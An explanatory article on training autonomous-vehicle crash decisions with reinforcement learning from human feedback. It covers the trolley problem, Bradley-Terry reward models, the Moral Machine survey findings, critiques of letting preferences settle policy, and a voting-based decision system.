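# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for ethical choices by connected autonomous vehicles in traffic dilemmas

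## Unavoidable-harm crashes and how a vehicle learns from human feedback

An autonomous vehicle drives itself without human supervision, at least in some conditions. A connected autonomous vehicle also exchanges data with other vehicles or roadside equipment. Both can face a traffic dilemma, in which every available action harms or endangers someone. Suppose three pedestrians step into the lane and the vehicle is too close to stop in time. If it stays in its lane, it hits all three. If it swerves left, it hits a cyclist. If it swerves right, it hits a concrete wall and probably injures its one passenger.

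Some researchers want a vehicle's action in an unavoidable-harm crash to match what people would judge right, so they train the driving software on people's moral judgments. One technique for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through the chatbot ChatGPT. Most of the resulting systems are research prototypes that have been tested on abstract scenarios or in simulation, not on public roads. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes one such prototype, which overrides the ordinary driving system only when braking cannot prevent a collision, and then chooses between staying, swerving left and swerving right.

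### Why crashing involves a moral choice

Goodall (2014) argued in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that better sensors will not eliminate unavoidable crashes. An automated vehicle waiting at a traffic signal with queued cars on every side could not avoid a crash if a distracted truck driver came up from behind, even if it had complete knowledge of the scene and could react instantly. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, meaning that every path the machine could take eventually leads to a collision.

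A human driver facing an unavoidable crash improvises, but in Goodall's account the vehicle cannot, because a programmer settled its response months or years earlier. The programmer had time to think about the choice, so it invites moral scrutiny that a driver's panicked swerve does not.

Goodall illustrated the difficulty with a two-lane bridge. An oncoming bus drifts into the vehicle's lane. The vehicle can drive off the bridge (a certain and severe crash, but nobody else is in it), hit the bus head-on (a moderate crash), or try to squeeze past on the right, which ends well only if the bus driver corrects course and very badly otherwise. A simple way to compare the paths is to add up the severity of each possible outcome, weighted by how likely it is:

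f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

Here X is a path, x is one of its possible outcomes, P is the probability of that outcome and s is its severity. In the bridge example, using invented numbers, suppose squeezing past the bus carries a 90% chance of a crash with severity 10, for a total of 9. If driving off the bridge scores 8 and the head-on crash with the bus scores 6, the vehicle chooses the head-on crash because it has the lowest score. If the bus is full of children, the severity of both bus crashes goes up, and the same calculation may send the vehicle off the bridge with its passenger inside. Engineers can try to estimate P from data, but they cannot measure s until someone decides how a death compares with an injury and whether the number and age of the people on the bus should count.

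### From Foot's tram to the self-driving car

Writers on these crashes usually cite the trolley problem, which Foot (1967) introduced as a side example in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. The driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two tracks, with five men working on one and one man on the other. Foot compared this with the case of a judge who can stop a murderous riot only by having an innocent man executed. Both cases trade one life for five, and Foot asked why most people accept the driver steering toward the one man but are appalled by the judge having the innocent man executed.

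The traditional answer, the doctrine of double effect, distinguishes the cases by intention, since the driver foresees a death while the judge aims at one. Foot preferred to distinguish them by duty, arguing that people have a strict duty not to injure others and a weaker duty to help them. The driver will injure someone whichever way the tram goes, so the driver should injure as few people as possible. The judge would be injuring one man in order to help others, which is much harder to defend.

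The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the problem and did much to develop it. In the version most people now know, a bystander at a switch replaces the driver. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) lists the substitutions that adapt this version to automated vehicles: the vehicle replaces the trolley, its pre-programmed software replaces the bystander, and a road with a barrier along it replaces the track. The second substitution is questionable. A bystander can claim to have no responsibility for the switch, but software that is already steering the vehicle looks more like Foot's driver, whose case Foot thought was the easy one.

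*Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) traces the comparison with the trolley problem from a 2009 book by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who were thinking of driverless trains, through an early paper on self-driving cars by Patrick Lin, to a wave of press coverage from about 2015. Much of that coverage followed the work behind the Moral Machine, an online survey that asked millions of people about cartoon versions of such cases.

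Many philosophers dislike the comparison with the trolley problem. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids agreed that engineers must program a response to unavoidable collisions and called the analogy "tempting", but argued that the two problems differ in important ways. One obvious difference is that a vehicle can only estimate who will die, whereas a thought experiment stipulates it. Foot had already noticed that in real life the man on the track might find a foothold and cling on as the tram went by. Other critics say that true dilemmas are too rare to matter.

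John Harris's objection, which Nyholm reports, applies most directly to RLHF. Harris holds that a society should settle matters of life and death by slow legal and moral deliberation, not by collecting gut reactions to cartoons. He was responding to the survey's designers, who had argued that a solution agreed among ethicists would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to use the vehicles. Both points seem right, and they are compatible because a designer can learn from public judgments what people will put up with without letting those judgments settle what the vehicle ought to do.

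### States, actions, rewards and policies

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to improve a numerical score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and it starts out close to random. The designer writes only the reward, and over many rounds training makes rewarded actions more likely, until the policy amounts to something like "on when below 70, off otherwise".

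Reinforcement learning for a vehicle has the same parts. Mbrice and colleagues describe the state with 40 numbers, including the vehicle's speed, its passenger count, its position in the lane and the number of pedestrians in each of the three directions. The policy is a small neural network that gives each action a probability. Each scenario ends after a single decision, which gets one score, whereas a thermostat makes a series of decisions that each affect the next.

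The remaining part is the reward, which is harder to specify here than for a thermostat. A designer might write "minimize casualties" and subtract one point for each person injured. In the opening example, staying in the lane then scores −3 and each swerve scores −1, so the rule excludes staying but can't decide between the cyclist and the passenger. The designer can add a term for that choice, and then another for the next gap. Simple rules also go wrong when a machine applies them literally. Goodall pointed out that a ban on harming people would forbid emergency braking, since hard braking can give the passengers whiplash.

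Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made the same complaint more generally. They argued that listing every ethically relevant situation takes too much work and may be impossible, and that the right judgment may change with the circumstances. In one of their demonstrations, a robot crosses a ten-by-ten grid to fetch milk. It gets 20 points for reaching the milk and loses a point for every other move. There are also 16 babies on the floor, but the reward doesn't account for them. All 48,620 of the shortest routes to the milk therefore score the same, whether or not they go over a baby.

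Wu and Lin's remedy was to add rewards and penalties that pull the robot toward what humans usually do, and they also tried it on simple driving tasks. But they generated the "human" behaviour themselves, from random walks that obeyed ethical rules. So the experiments show that the mechanism works when the human data already contain the right ethics, but they don't test that assumption, which is the one most worth checking.

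### Collecting comparisons

RLHF replaces the hand-written reward with one fitted to people's judgments. The modern version goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. Researchers collect people's comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and then train a policy against that model.

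Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with pairwise comparisons, in which a person judges which of two outcomes or actions is better. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors two clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer, and a whole task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a policy to drive with the flow of traffic in a game, although the researchers did not know how to write a reward for that by hand. The method is attractive for vehicles mainly because people can often recognize good driving without being able to define it.

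The contractors could also mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or as impossible to compare, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. A forced choice allows neither answer. With many raters, indifference still shows up as a roughly even split. But a rater who thinks nobody should choose between these victims has to pick one anyway, and that answer looks like any other in the data.

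### Turning comparisons into scores

A reward model is a model that researchers train on human judgments so that it gives each possible action a score. The standard way to get from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The scores of the two actions are r_A and r_B, and σ converts their difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. If r_A − r_B = 1, then σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.731, so about 73 raters in 100 should prefer A.

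| Score gap r_A − r_B | Raters in 100 who prefer A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 62 |
| 1 | 73 |
| 2 | 88 |
| 3 | 95 |

Fitting infers the scores from the raters' choices. The reward model begins with arbitrary scores. For each comparison, the training procedure computes a penalty, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is small when the chosen option already has the higher score. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen option scores 1 point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. The procedure then adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty.

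In the earlier example of the three pedestrians, the cyclist and the wall, suppose 73 of 100 raters prefer hitting the wall to hitting the cyclist, and 95 of 100 prefer the wall to the pedestrians. The fitted scores are then about 0 for the wall, −1 for the cyclist and −2.9 for the pedestrians. The gap of 1.9 between the cyclist and the pedestrians implies that 87 of 100 raters would choose to hit the cyclist over the pedestrians, though none were asked to compare the two. If real raters split 60 to 40 on that question, perhaps because the cyclist was riding lawfully and the pedestrians were not, no set of scores with one number per option can match all three results.

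The scores also have no zero point. In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress that comparisons identify only differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged. A reward model of this kind can therefore rank three terrible options, but its scores cannot show that all three are unacceptable.

The gap between two scores depends only on how often raters agree, so it doesn't measure how much is at stake. If a vehicle must either scratch its paint or dent its bumper, and 95 raters in 100 choose the scratch, the gap is about 2.9. If the vehicle must kill one of two people, and the raters split 60 to 40, the gap is about 0.4, roughly a seventh as large. People may well tend to agree more when the difference matters more, which would make agreement a rough guide to importance, but the bumper case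 shows that this guide can be badly wrong. Using these scores as the severity s in Goodall's formula would therefore be a mistake.

A figure of 73 in 100 can also come from very different groups of people. Every rater might be mildly unsure and pick A about three times in four, or 73 people might always pick A while 27 always pick B and consider A an outrage. Pooled data give the same score for both groups. If the policy then takes the highest-scoring action, the vehicle does A every time, and the 27 have no influence on it. So the fitting step already aggregates many people's judgments into one decision rule, even when nobody intended it to.

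Researchers can ask raters how strongly they prefer one option over another, but according to Lambert, they usually discard that information and keep only which option won. Meta's language model Llama 2 was an exception. Its developers required a wider gap between the options' scores when the rater had expressed a stronger preference, then dropped the method in Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk. Strength of preference is some of the most useful information a rater can give about a traffic dilemma, even if discarding it may be sensible for a chatbot.

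### Training the policy

With the reward model in place, ordinary reinforcement learning can begin. The policy tries actions in many scenarios, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability toward the actions that scored better than expected. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Mbrice and colleagues also use. PPO limits how far the policy moves in one update. Suppose the policy swerves left with probability 0.30 in some scenario, and swerving left scores better than expected. With the common limit of 20%, the algorithm gives no further credit for raising that probability past 0.36 in this round. It then gathers new attempts and repeats the process.

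This caution is needed because the reward model is only an approximation. Liu and colleagues warn that without restrictions, training can move a policy far from its starting point and lead it to exploit weaknesses in the reward model without getting any better at what people wanted. Language-model developers usually also add a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a trusted earlier version. In the case of vehicles, suppose no rater ever saw a scenario with a wheelchair user on the pavement. The reward model still produces a score for driving onto that pavement, and if that score happens to be high, training will make the policy more likely to do it.

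A learned reward handles more cases than "minimize casualties" but is harder to inspect. It broke the tie between the cyclist and the passenger because raters had a view on it. Mbrice and colleagues chose RLHF for roughly this reason: the hand-written rule is simple to state but leaves out the duties and context that people consider in such cases. However, anyone can read the hand-written rule, object to it and amend it before a vehicle uses it, which is close to the public deliberation that Harris asks for. A learned reward consists of network weights, so an engineer can find out what it penalizes only by testing it on cases. If the raters dislike swerving as such, the reward model will score swerves lower, even those that would save lives.

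### Four kinds of test

Researchers check systems like these in four main ways, and a good result on one implies little about the others.

The easiest test is to set aside some of the human comparisons, train the model on the rest, and measure how often it predicts the answers it has not seen. Christiano and colleagues held back about 37% of the data for each of their reward models. A high score shows that the model has captured how these raters answer questions of this type, but not whether their answers were wise or whether other people would have given them. Disagreement among raters also limits the score. If they split 73 to 27 on a question, even a perfect model will be wrong about 27 of every 100 individual answers.

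To measure agreement with a written rule, researchers use a codebook to fix the correct action for each scenario in advance, then count how often the policy picks it. Mbrice and colleagues measure accuracy this way. The test shows whether training reproduced the rule, but low agreement alone doesn't show whether training failed or the raters disagreed with the codebook, and these problems call for opposite remedies. If the rule prescribes the same action in nearly every scenario, a policy that ignores its input and always takes that action will also score very high.

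In simulation, the policy controls a moving virtual vehicle, and a hardware-in-the-loop test adds real vehicle hardware running against a simulated road. These tests can show whether the vehicle completes the swerve in time, whether the computer responds fast enough, and what the vehicle hits. But the pedestrians still move as a programmer decided they would, and executing a manoeuvre cleanly is no evidence that it was the right one. Mbrice and colleagues matched their 40 numbers to the features available in CARLA, a driving simulator, but they scored the scenarios as lists of numbers and did not drive a simulated vehicle through them.

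To assess injury risk, researchers have the software plan a path through recordings of real traffic, then estimate for each person how likely a collision is and how severe the injuries would be. This method comes closest to what the vehicle would meet in daily use, and it shows who bears more risk under one policy than under another. But people in a recording cannot react, so a cyclist who would have braked when the vehicle moved over keeps riding. The injury estimates also depend on a separate model, and low total risk does not mean that the public would consider its distribution fair.

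None of the four is a road test, and a road test probably could not settle the matter. Goodall cites a calculation that an automated vehicle would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 99% confidence, that it has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Only some of those crashes involve traffic dilemmas, so learning how a vehicle behaves in dilemmas would take even more miles.

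## What the Moral Machine asked and what people answered

The largest collection of human judgments on traffic dilemmas comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories. The researchers called the site a "serious game". After each session, visitors saw which character they had spared most and how their priorities compared with everyone else's, and they could share the result with friends.

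### Two pictures and a click

Every dilemma began with a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The visitor saw two pictures, one of the car staying on course and killing one group, the other of it swerving and killing another. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal, and swerving kills the car's three passengers (a man, a woman and a boy). The visitor had to answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the pictures, with no option to treat both groups alike.

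The software filled each group with one to five of 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, doctors, executives, athletes, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve tested six factors, with two dilemmas for each factor: humans against pets, more lives against fewer, young against old, women against men, fit against large, and high status against low. The thirteenth was entirely random. In every dilemma the software also varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The nine factors together allowed about 26 million possible dilemmas.

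Awad and colleagues matched the two sides closely. If a gender dilemma had a girl and a female doctor on one side, it had a boy and a male doctor on the other, so if people spared one gender more often over thousands of such dilemmas, gender has to be the reason. The published analysis of status compares only executives with homeless people, so the result is narrower than its name suggests.

### The average marginal component effect

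To separate the nine factors, the researchers computed an average marginal component effect for each. This is the difference that one feature makes to a group's chance of survival, averaged over everything else that varied:

effect of age = average over contexts c of [ P(spared | young, c) − P(spared | old, c) ]

In an invented example, 1,000 dilemmas each set a child against an elderly person. In 500 of them the child crosses legally, and visitors spare the child 450 times. The share of children spared minus the share of elderly people spared is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In the other 500 the child crosses on red, and visitors spare the child 300 times, for a difference of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The effect of age is the average of the two differences, 0.5.

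The actual effect for age was 0.49. Visitors spared exactly one side in every dilemma, so the share of choices that spared the younger group was (1 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.745, or about 75 in 100. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine effects, and the last column below converts each to a share in the same way.

| Group or action that visitors favoured | Effect | Choices in 100 |
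|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 76 |
| Young over elderly | 0.49 | 75 |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.35 | 68 |
| Higher over lower status | 0.35 | 68 |
| Fit over large | 0.16 | 58 |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55 |
| Staying over swerving | 0.06 | 53 |

Awad and colleagues singled out the three strongest preferences as possible building blocks for a universal machine ethics. Even these were far from unanimous. About one choice in five killed the humans and spared the pets, though some of those visitors may have misread the icons. The effects were larger among visitors who opened the optional written descriptions of the pictures.

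A single average for age does not show how much people's choices depended on whether the young were crossing legally. In dilemmas with female characters where the car was heading for the younger side, visitors spared the young 89% of the time if they were crossing legally and 66% of the time if they were not, according to figures in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019). Yet the nine averages have become a standard summary, and *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to measure how far language models' answers are from people's.

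The size of an effect also depends on which dilemmas the designers chose to show. In the published data, young characters always faced old ones and women always faced men. Awad and colleagues calculated that giving equal weight to dilemmas with the same kind of character on both sides would halve five of the effects. If a young group faces another young group half the time, it survives half of those dilemmas whatever visitors prefer. Its overall survival rate therefore drops from about 75% to 62%, while that of the elderly rises from 25% to 38%. The effect of age falls from 0.49 to about 0.25, though no one's preferences have changed. The effect of crossing legally would rise and exceed those of age and of being human. The researchers left such dilemmas out of the main results because they thought the comparison would be unfair. That is reasonable, but it means the ranking in the table partly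 reflects their design.

### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues computed the nine effects separately for each of 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, then grouped countries with similar results into three clusters. The Western cluster covers North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

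The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere and much stronger in the Southern one, and the preference for high status followed the same pattern. Southern respondents also had an unusually strong preference for women and fit people, and a weaker preference than others for humans over pets. Only the preferences for pedestrians and for people crossing legally were about equally strong in all three clusters. These are comparisons between countries, so a weak preference for the young in the East does not mean that people there would rather save the old.

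Some of the differences correlate with countries' economies and institutions. Where incomes are more unequal, respondents favored executives over homeless people more strongly. Respondents from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers, perhaps because they see more unpunished rule-breaking. The researchers took these patterns as a sign that the answers carry real information, and they probably do. But it is doubtful whether a country's cars should follow a preference that varies with its inequality.

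### Who took part

The site was open to anyone, so the sample consisted of people who had internet access, had heard of the site and were interested enough to visit it. About 70% of participants were men, and most were college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. The United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France were overrepresented.

Few elderly people answered the Moral Machine's dilemmas, although some of the dilemmas involved choosing whether to sacrifice the elderly. Awad and colleagues argued that their visitors resemble the people most likely to adopt self-driving cars early. That may be so, but such cars could also hit many people who will never own one.

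The researchers could check some of this, because 492,921 visitors filled in an optional survey about themselves. None of the six traits they examined, such as age, sex and income, reversed a preference. Older respondents still leaned toward sparing the young, and men still leaned toward sparing women. For the United States, the team reweighted the answers to match census figures on age, sex, income and education, and only the preference for sparing pedestrians changed much. Reweighting works only if, say, a 60-year-old woman who played the game thinks like one who didn't. The team did not repeat it for the other 129 countries.

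### Adding an option to treat people equally

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) raised the larger worry that asking whether a car should kill men or women had produced a preference that few people hold. They recruited 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples chosen to resemble each population, and randomly split them into two groups. One group had to choose whom the car should kill. The other could also choose to "treat the lives of" both sets of potential victims equally.

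When forced to choose, 87.7% of respondents saved women over men, but when they could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did so. For age, Paulo and colleagues report from the supplementary material that 96.1% saved children over the elderly when they had to choose. When equal treatment was an option, 77.3% preferred it and only 22.2% still chose to save the children. Adding that option also reduced support for saving more people from 99.6% to 60.0%, but this remained the most popular answer.

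In their published reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues objected that two of the three options mentioned killing, while the equality option did not. They argued that fewer people would choose equality if it were described as a car that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had anticipated some of this with a second study of 843 Americans, in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but support for ignoring age dropped to 61.1%, and 53.1% now wanted to spare the people obeying the law. The objection is therefore partly right, since the wording changed the figure for age a lot but hardly changed the figure for gender.

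Bigman and Gray also asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car decided by features of the situation, such as the number of people and whether it would have to swerve. The other also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. About 90% chose the car that ignored personal features.

Awad and colleagues also argued that a visitor who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it when clicking, since every dilemma varied at least one other thing. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have shrunk toward zero. The figures for gender support this argument to some extent. When gender was the only information given, nearly 88% of Bigman and Gray's respondents saved the women, but on the Moral Machine, where visitors could also consider the crossing signal or the car's path, the figure was about 56%. Many visitors apparently decided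 on other grounds. But the team's own evidence shows that the argument fails for status.

After their 13 dilemmas, visitors to the Moral Machine could adjust a slider for each factor, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people whose settings the team analysed, the preferences for sparing humans, more lives, the young and people obeying the law remained strong. For gender, fitness, staying on course and sparing pedestrians, the most common setting was the midpoint. The same was true for social status, although the same people had favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas. Awad and colleagues concluded that users would probably be unhappy if a car acted on the bias in their choices in the dilemmas.

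However, each slider started at the position implied by the visitor's own choices, not at the midpoint, so visitors had to overrule those choices to move it to equality. Paulo and colleagues suspect that a wish to be consistent kept some people from doing so, which would make the remaining preference for the young look stronger than it is.

### Impartiality needs a decision rule

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that earlier studies left open what a car that treats people equally would do. One example is an experiment by De Freitas and Cikara (2021), whose participants were morally outraged by cars programmed to deliberately kill a particular social group, even when it was not the group they favoured. Cars that chose victims at random outraged them less, which De Freitas and Cikara took as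 support for random choice. Paulo and colleagues think participants may have liked random choice mainly because it was the only option that ignored who the victims were.

They call this impartiality, which means taking no account of victims' personal characteristics. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Bernard Gert, for whom impartiality only excludes certain reasons from a decision. An engineer therefore still needs a rule that picks an action. If a car is heading for a woman and could swerve into a man, tossing a coin is impartial, and so is always staying on course. The woman has an even chance of being spared if the car tosses a coin, but none if it always stays on course. Many people would hesitate to call the second rule equal treatment, so the authors prefer the word impartiality.

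Some impartial rules also do badly in particular cases. Suppose a car will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. If the car follows a rule of inaction, both die. If it chooses at random among the three actions, both die a third of the time. Under the rule "save as many as possible", the car should swerve, but the rule doesn't determine the direction. Combining the last two rules solves the problem, because the car can first rule out staying on course and then choose at random between left and right.

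To find out which rule people would want, Paulo and colleagues gave 102 online participants three dilemmas: a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, and a man or a woman. Each dilemma had three versions, and every participant answered all nine. Two of the answers always named a person to save or kill. The third was an impartial rule that differed between versions: choose at random, alternate between the two kinds of victim, or take no action.

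Participants chose the impartial answer 68% of the time. They chose it most often when it meant inaction (76%), less often when it meant random choice (67%), and least often when it meant alternation (61%). Their answers varied more by dilemma than by the form impartiality took. They chose impartiality 90% of the time on gender and 74% on status, but only 41% on age, where the other 59% of answers favored saving the young.

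With 102 people, any of these percentages could easily be off by several points, so the gap between random choice and alternation deserves little weight. Inaction's lead is more convincing because other work agrees with it. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a study whose participants wanted the car to stay in its lane and brake hard by default, even when that did not produce the best outcome. On the Moral Machine, however, staying on course had the smallest effect of all nine factors. The results are compatible because Moral Machine visitors could decide based on the victims' features, while Paulo's participants could choose inaction to avoid comparing victims. Paulo and colleagues suggest that inaction appeals to people because nobody deliberately decides to kill. This is close to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not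 acting, so a critic could fairly argue that the most popular impartial rule is popular because of a bias.

Surveys have not settled whether people want age to be ignored. Support for ignoring it was 77% when the option was described as treating lives equally, 61% when the description mentioned killing, and 41% when it spelled out a rule. The samples also differed, so the wording may not explain the whole drop. Still, different surveys can be cited to claim either that the public rejects age as a factor or that it insists on it.

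### From what people prefer to what a car should do

Even if the questions were perfect and everyone had answered, it would not follow that cars should do what most people prefer. John Harris's complaint about collecting gut reactions applies here, and others have made it more specific. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that respondents may be expressing personal desires or prejudices, and that designers who build these into vehicles would be confusing preferences with values. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) describes how the same confusion can enter testing. If people strongly prefer sparing more lives, researchers may conclude that this is the "right" decision and grade an algorithm against it, but a high grade would show only that the algorithm agrees with the majority.

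Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the Moral Machine that made visitors choose between Black and white pedestrians. The pooled answers might well have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that people want cars on the road to discriminate by race. The same reasoning seems to apply to the preference for executives over homeless people.

Awad and colleagues wrote that policymakers should not treat the data as the final word and that public preferences need not be the main arbiter of policy. They argued for measuring those preferences because public acceptance matters in practice. For example, a government that refuses to favour children should know that it will have to explain itself when a car kills one. German ethics rules from 2017 forbid any distinction by age, so they do not allow cars to favour children.

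Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) make a more demanding proposal in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*. They propose using deliberation to screen public preferences for bias and test them against established ethical theories. Only attitudes that are widely held, survive the screening and have support from several theories should shape policy. Earlier research by one of the three found that people put "abled" victims ahead of disabled ones in emergencies, and the screening is presumably meant to filter out preferences like that.

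Both positions require someone to review the survey data before they influence the car. A minister or a committee reads the survey, keeps some of it and rejects the rest. RLHF trains the reward model directly on the answers, so unless the developers add a review step, no one decides to remove the preference for sparing executives. The reply that the data only inform policy is a good defence of the survey, but not of a reward model trained on the raw answers or of a voting system built on them, which a later project attempted.

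### What a reward model would inherit

The Bradley-Terry model gives a rough idea of what such a reward model would contain. If visitors spared the higher-status person 67.5 times in 100, the two people's scores differ by about 0.73. Crossing legally also adds 0.73, and being a woman adds about 0.24. Suppose a homeless man crosses on green while a female executive crosses on red. If the scores simply add up, she gets 0.97 for status and gender, he gets 0.73 for obeying the signal, and saving her scores 0.24 higher. Real answers would not add up so neatly, as the case of children crossing on red shows, but a simple model fitted to them could easily contain trade-offs like this.

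A policy that always takes the highest-scoring action would exaggerate the preferences of Moral Machine visitors. They saved women over men only 56 times in 100, but the car would kill the man every time the two sides were otherwise equal. Pooling answers from all countries would similarly favor the largest groups of visitors. The best-represented country in the cluster analysis had 448,125 respondents and the smallest had 101, so the small groups would have little effect on a single model trained on everyone.

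Bigman and Gray note that a car can treat people equally by ignoring personal features or failing to detect them. The Moral Machine varied its features at random, so a developer could drop age, gender, fitness and status from the data and still estimate the average effects of the number of people, the crossing signal and the car's path. Age is harder to exclude on a real road, because a vehicle's sensors detect height and walking speed, and a model can use those to infer who is a child. Dropping features also doesn't show whether people would want the car to choose at random or stay in its lane regardless of who is in the way. Visitors couldn't give either answer, so the developer has to choose such a rule or collect new judgments about it.

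The scenarios also left out uncertainty. Respondents knew whether each character was a child or an adult, and that every collision would be fatal. Awad and colleagues admit that this is technologically unrealistic and say they needed it to keep the project manageable. A real vehicle might estimate a 60% chance that the figure ahead is a child and a 30% chance that a collision would be fatal, but none of the 40 million answers dealt with such a case.

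## Averaging the moral judgments of 1.3 million people

The Moral Machine team wrote that public preferences should inform policy but not dictate it. Three of its members also helped to build a system that uses those preferences to decide who is harmed in a crash. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 visitors to the website to build a rule that can pick from any list of crash outcomes almost instantly. They reasoned that ethicists have never agreed on the right principles, so a machine may have to settle for an approximation that society can agree on.

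The system is a precursor to the RLHF designs. It learns scores from pairwise comparisons, as a reward model does, but it does not train a driving policy. It only ranks possible outcomes, which another part of the car has to list. Noothigattu and colleagues meant it as a last resort, for when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle the choice.

### One weight vector per voter

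RLHF normally pools everyone's comparisons, but Noothigattu and colleagues kept each voter's comparisons separate at first. They began by collecting the comparisons and describing each outcome with 23 numbers, written x. These encode whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, the number of each of the 20 characters, and the total number of victims.

The second step fits a weight vector β to each voter, with one weight per feature. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results gives the outcome's score for that voter, β·x. The chance that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is

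P(x preferred to z) = Φ(β·x − β·z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This is the Thurstone-Mosteller model, a close relative of Bradley-Terry. A score gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.84. The fitted β is the one that makes the voter's actual answers most probable.

The third step averages all the voters' vectors, and the fourth picks the outcome that scores highest under that average. In an invented example with three voters and two features (pedestrians killed and passengers killed), the car can stay in its lane and kill two pedestrians, or swerve into a wall and kill its three passengers.

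| Voter | Weights (pedestrian, passenger) | Score for staying | Score for swerving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, −1) | −2 | −3 | Stay |
| B | (−1, −1) | −2 | −3 | Stay |
| C | (−4, −1) | −8 | −3 | Swerve |
| Average | (−2, −1) | −4 | −3 | Swerve |

The average matches C's choice rather than A and B's because C's weights are larger. In this model, large weights mean consistent answers. A and B would each choose to stay about 84 times in 100, while C almost never would. Perhaps people who care a lot should outweigh people who hardly care, but consistency is a poor measure of caring. Someone who clicks through the dilemmas on the rule "always save the pedestrians" gets large weights, while someone who agonizes over each one may get small ones.

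### Why the averaging happens in advance

Ideally, the car would work out how each of the 1.3 million voters ranks the available outcomes and then hold an election. Because it has only "a split second" to decide, Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the voters' preferences offline into 23 weights. The car stores these weights and needs 23 multiplications to evaluate each outcome.

An election also needs a voting rule, and different rules can pick different winners. Plurality counts first places, the Borda count gives points for every place in a ranking, and Copeland's rule counts head-to-head victories. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of rule makes little difference with their averaged model. The highest-scoring outcome wins or ties for first place under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalizes an option for gaining support. The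 proof compares rankings in pairs. If outcome a scores higher than outcome b, any ranking with a above b is at least as likely as the same ranking with the two swapped, so a rule that meets these conditions has no basis for choosing b over a.

They also proved that, under Borda or Copeland, removing a losing outcome never changes the winner, but this isn't guaranteed with real electorates. Suppose half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Borda elects x. If u and v drop out, Borda elects y, even though no voter has changed their mind. It would be alarming if a car switched from staying in its lane to swerving left because it detected that the right shoulder was blocked.

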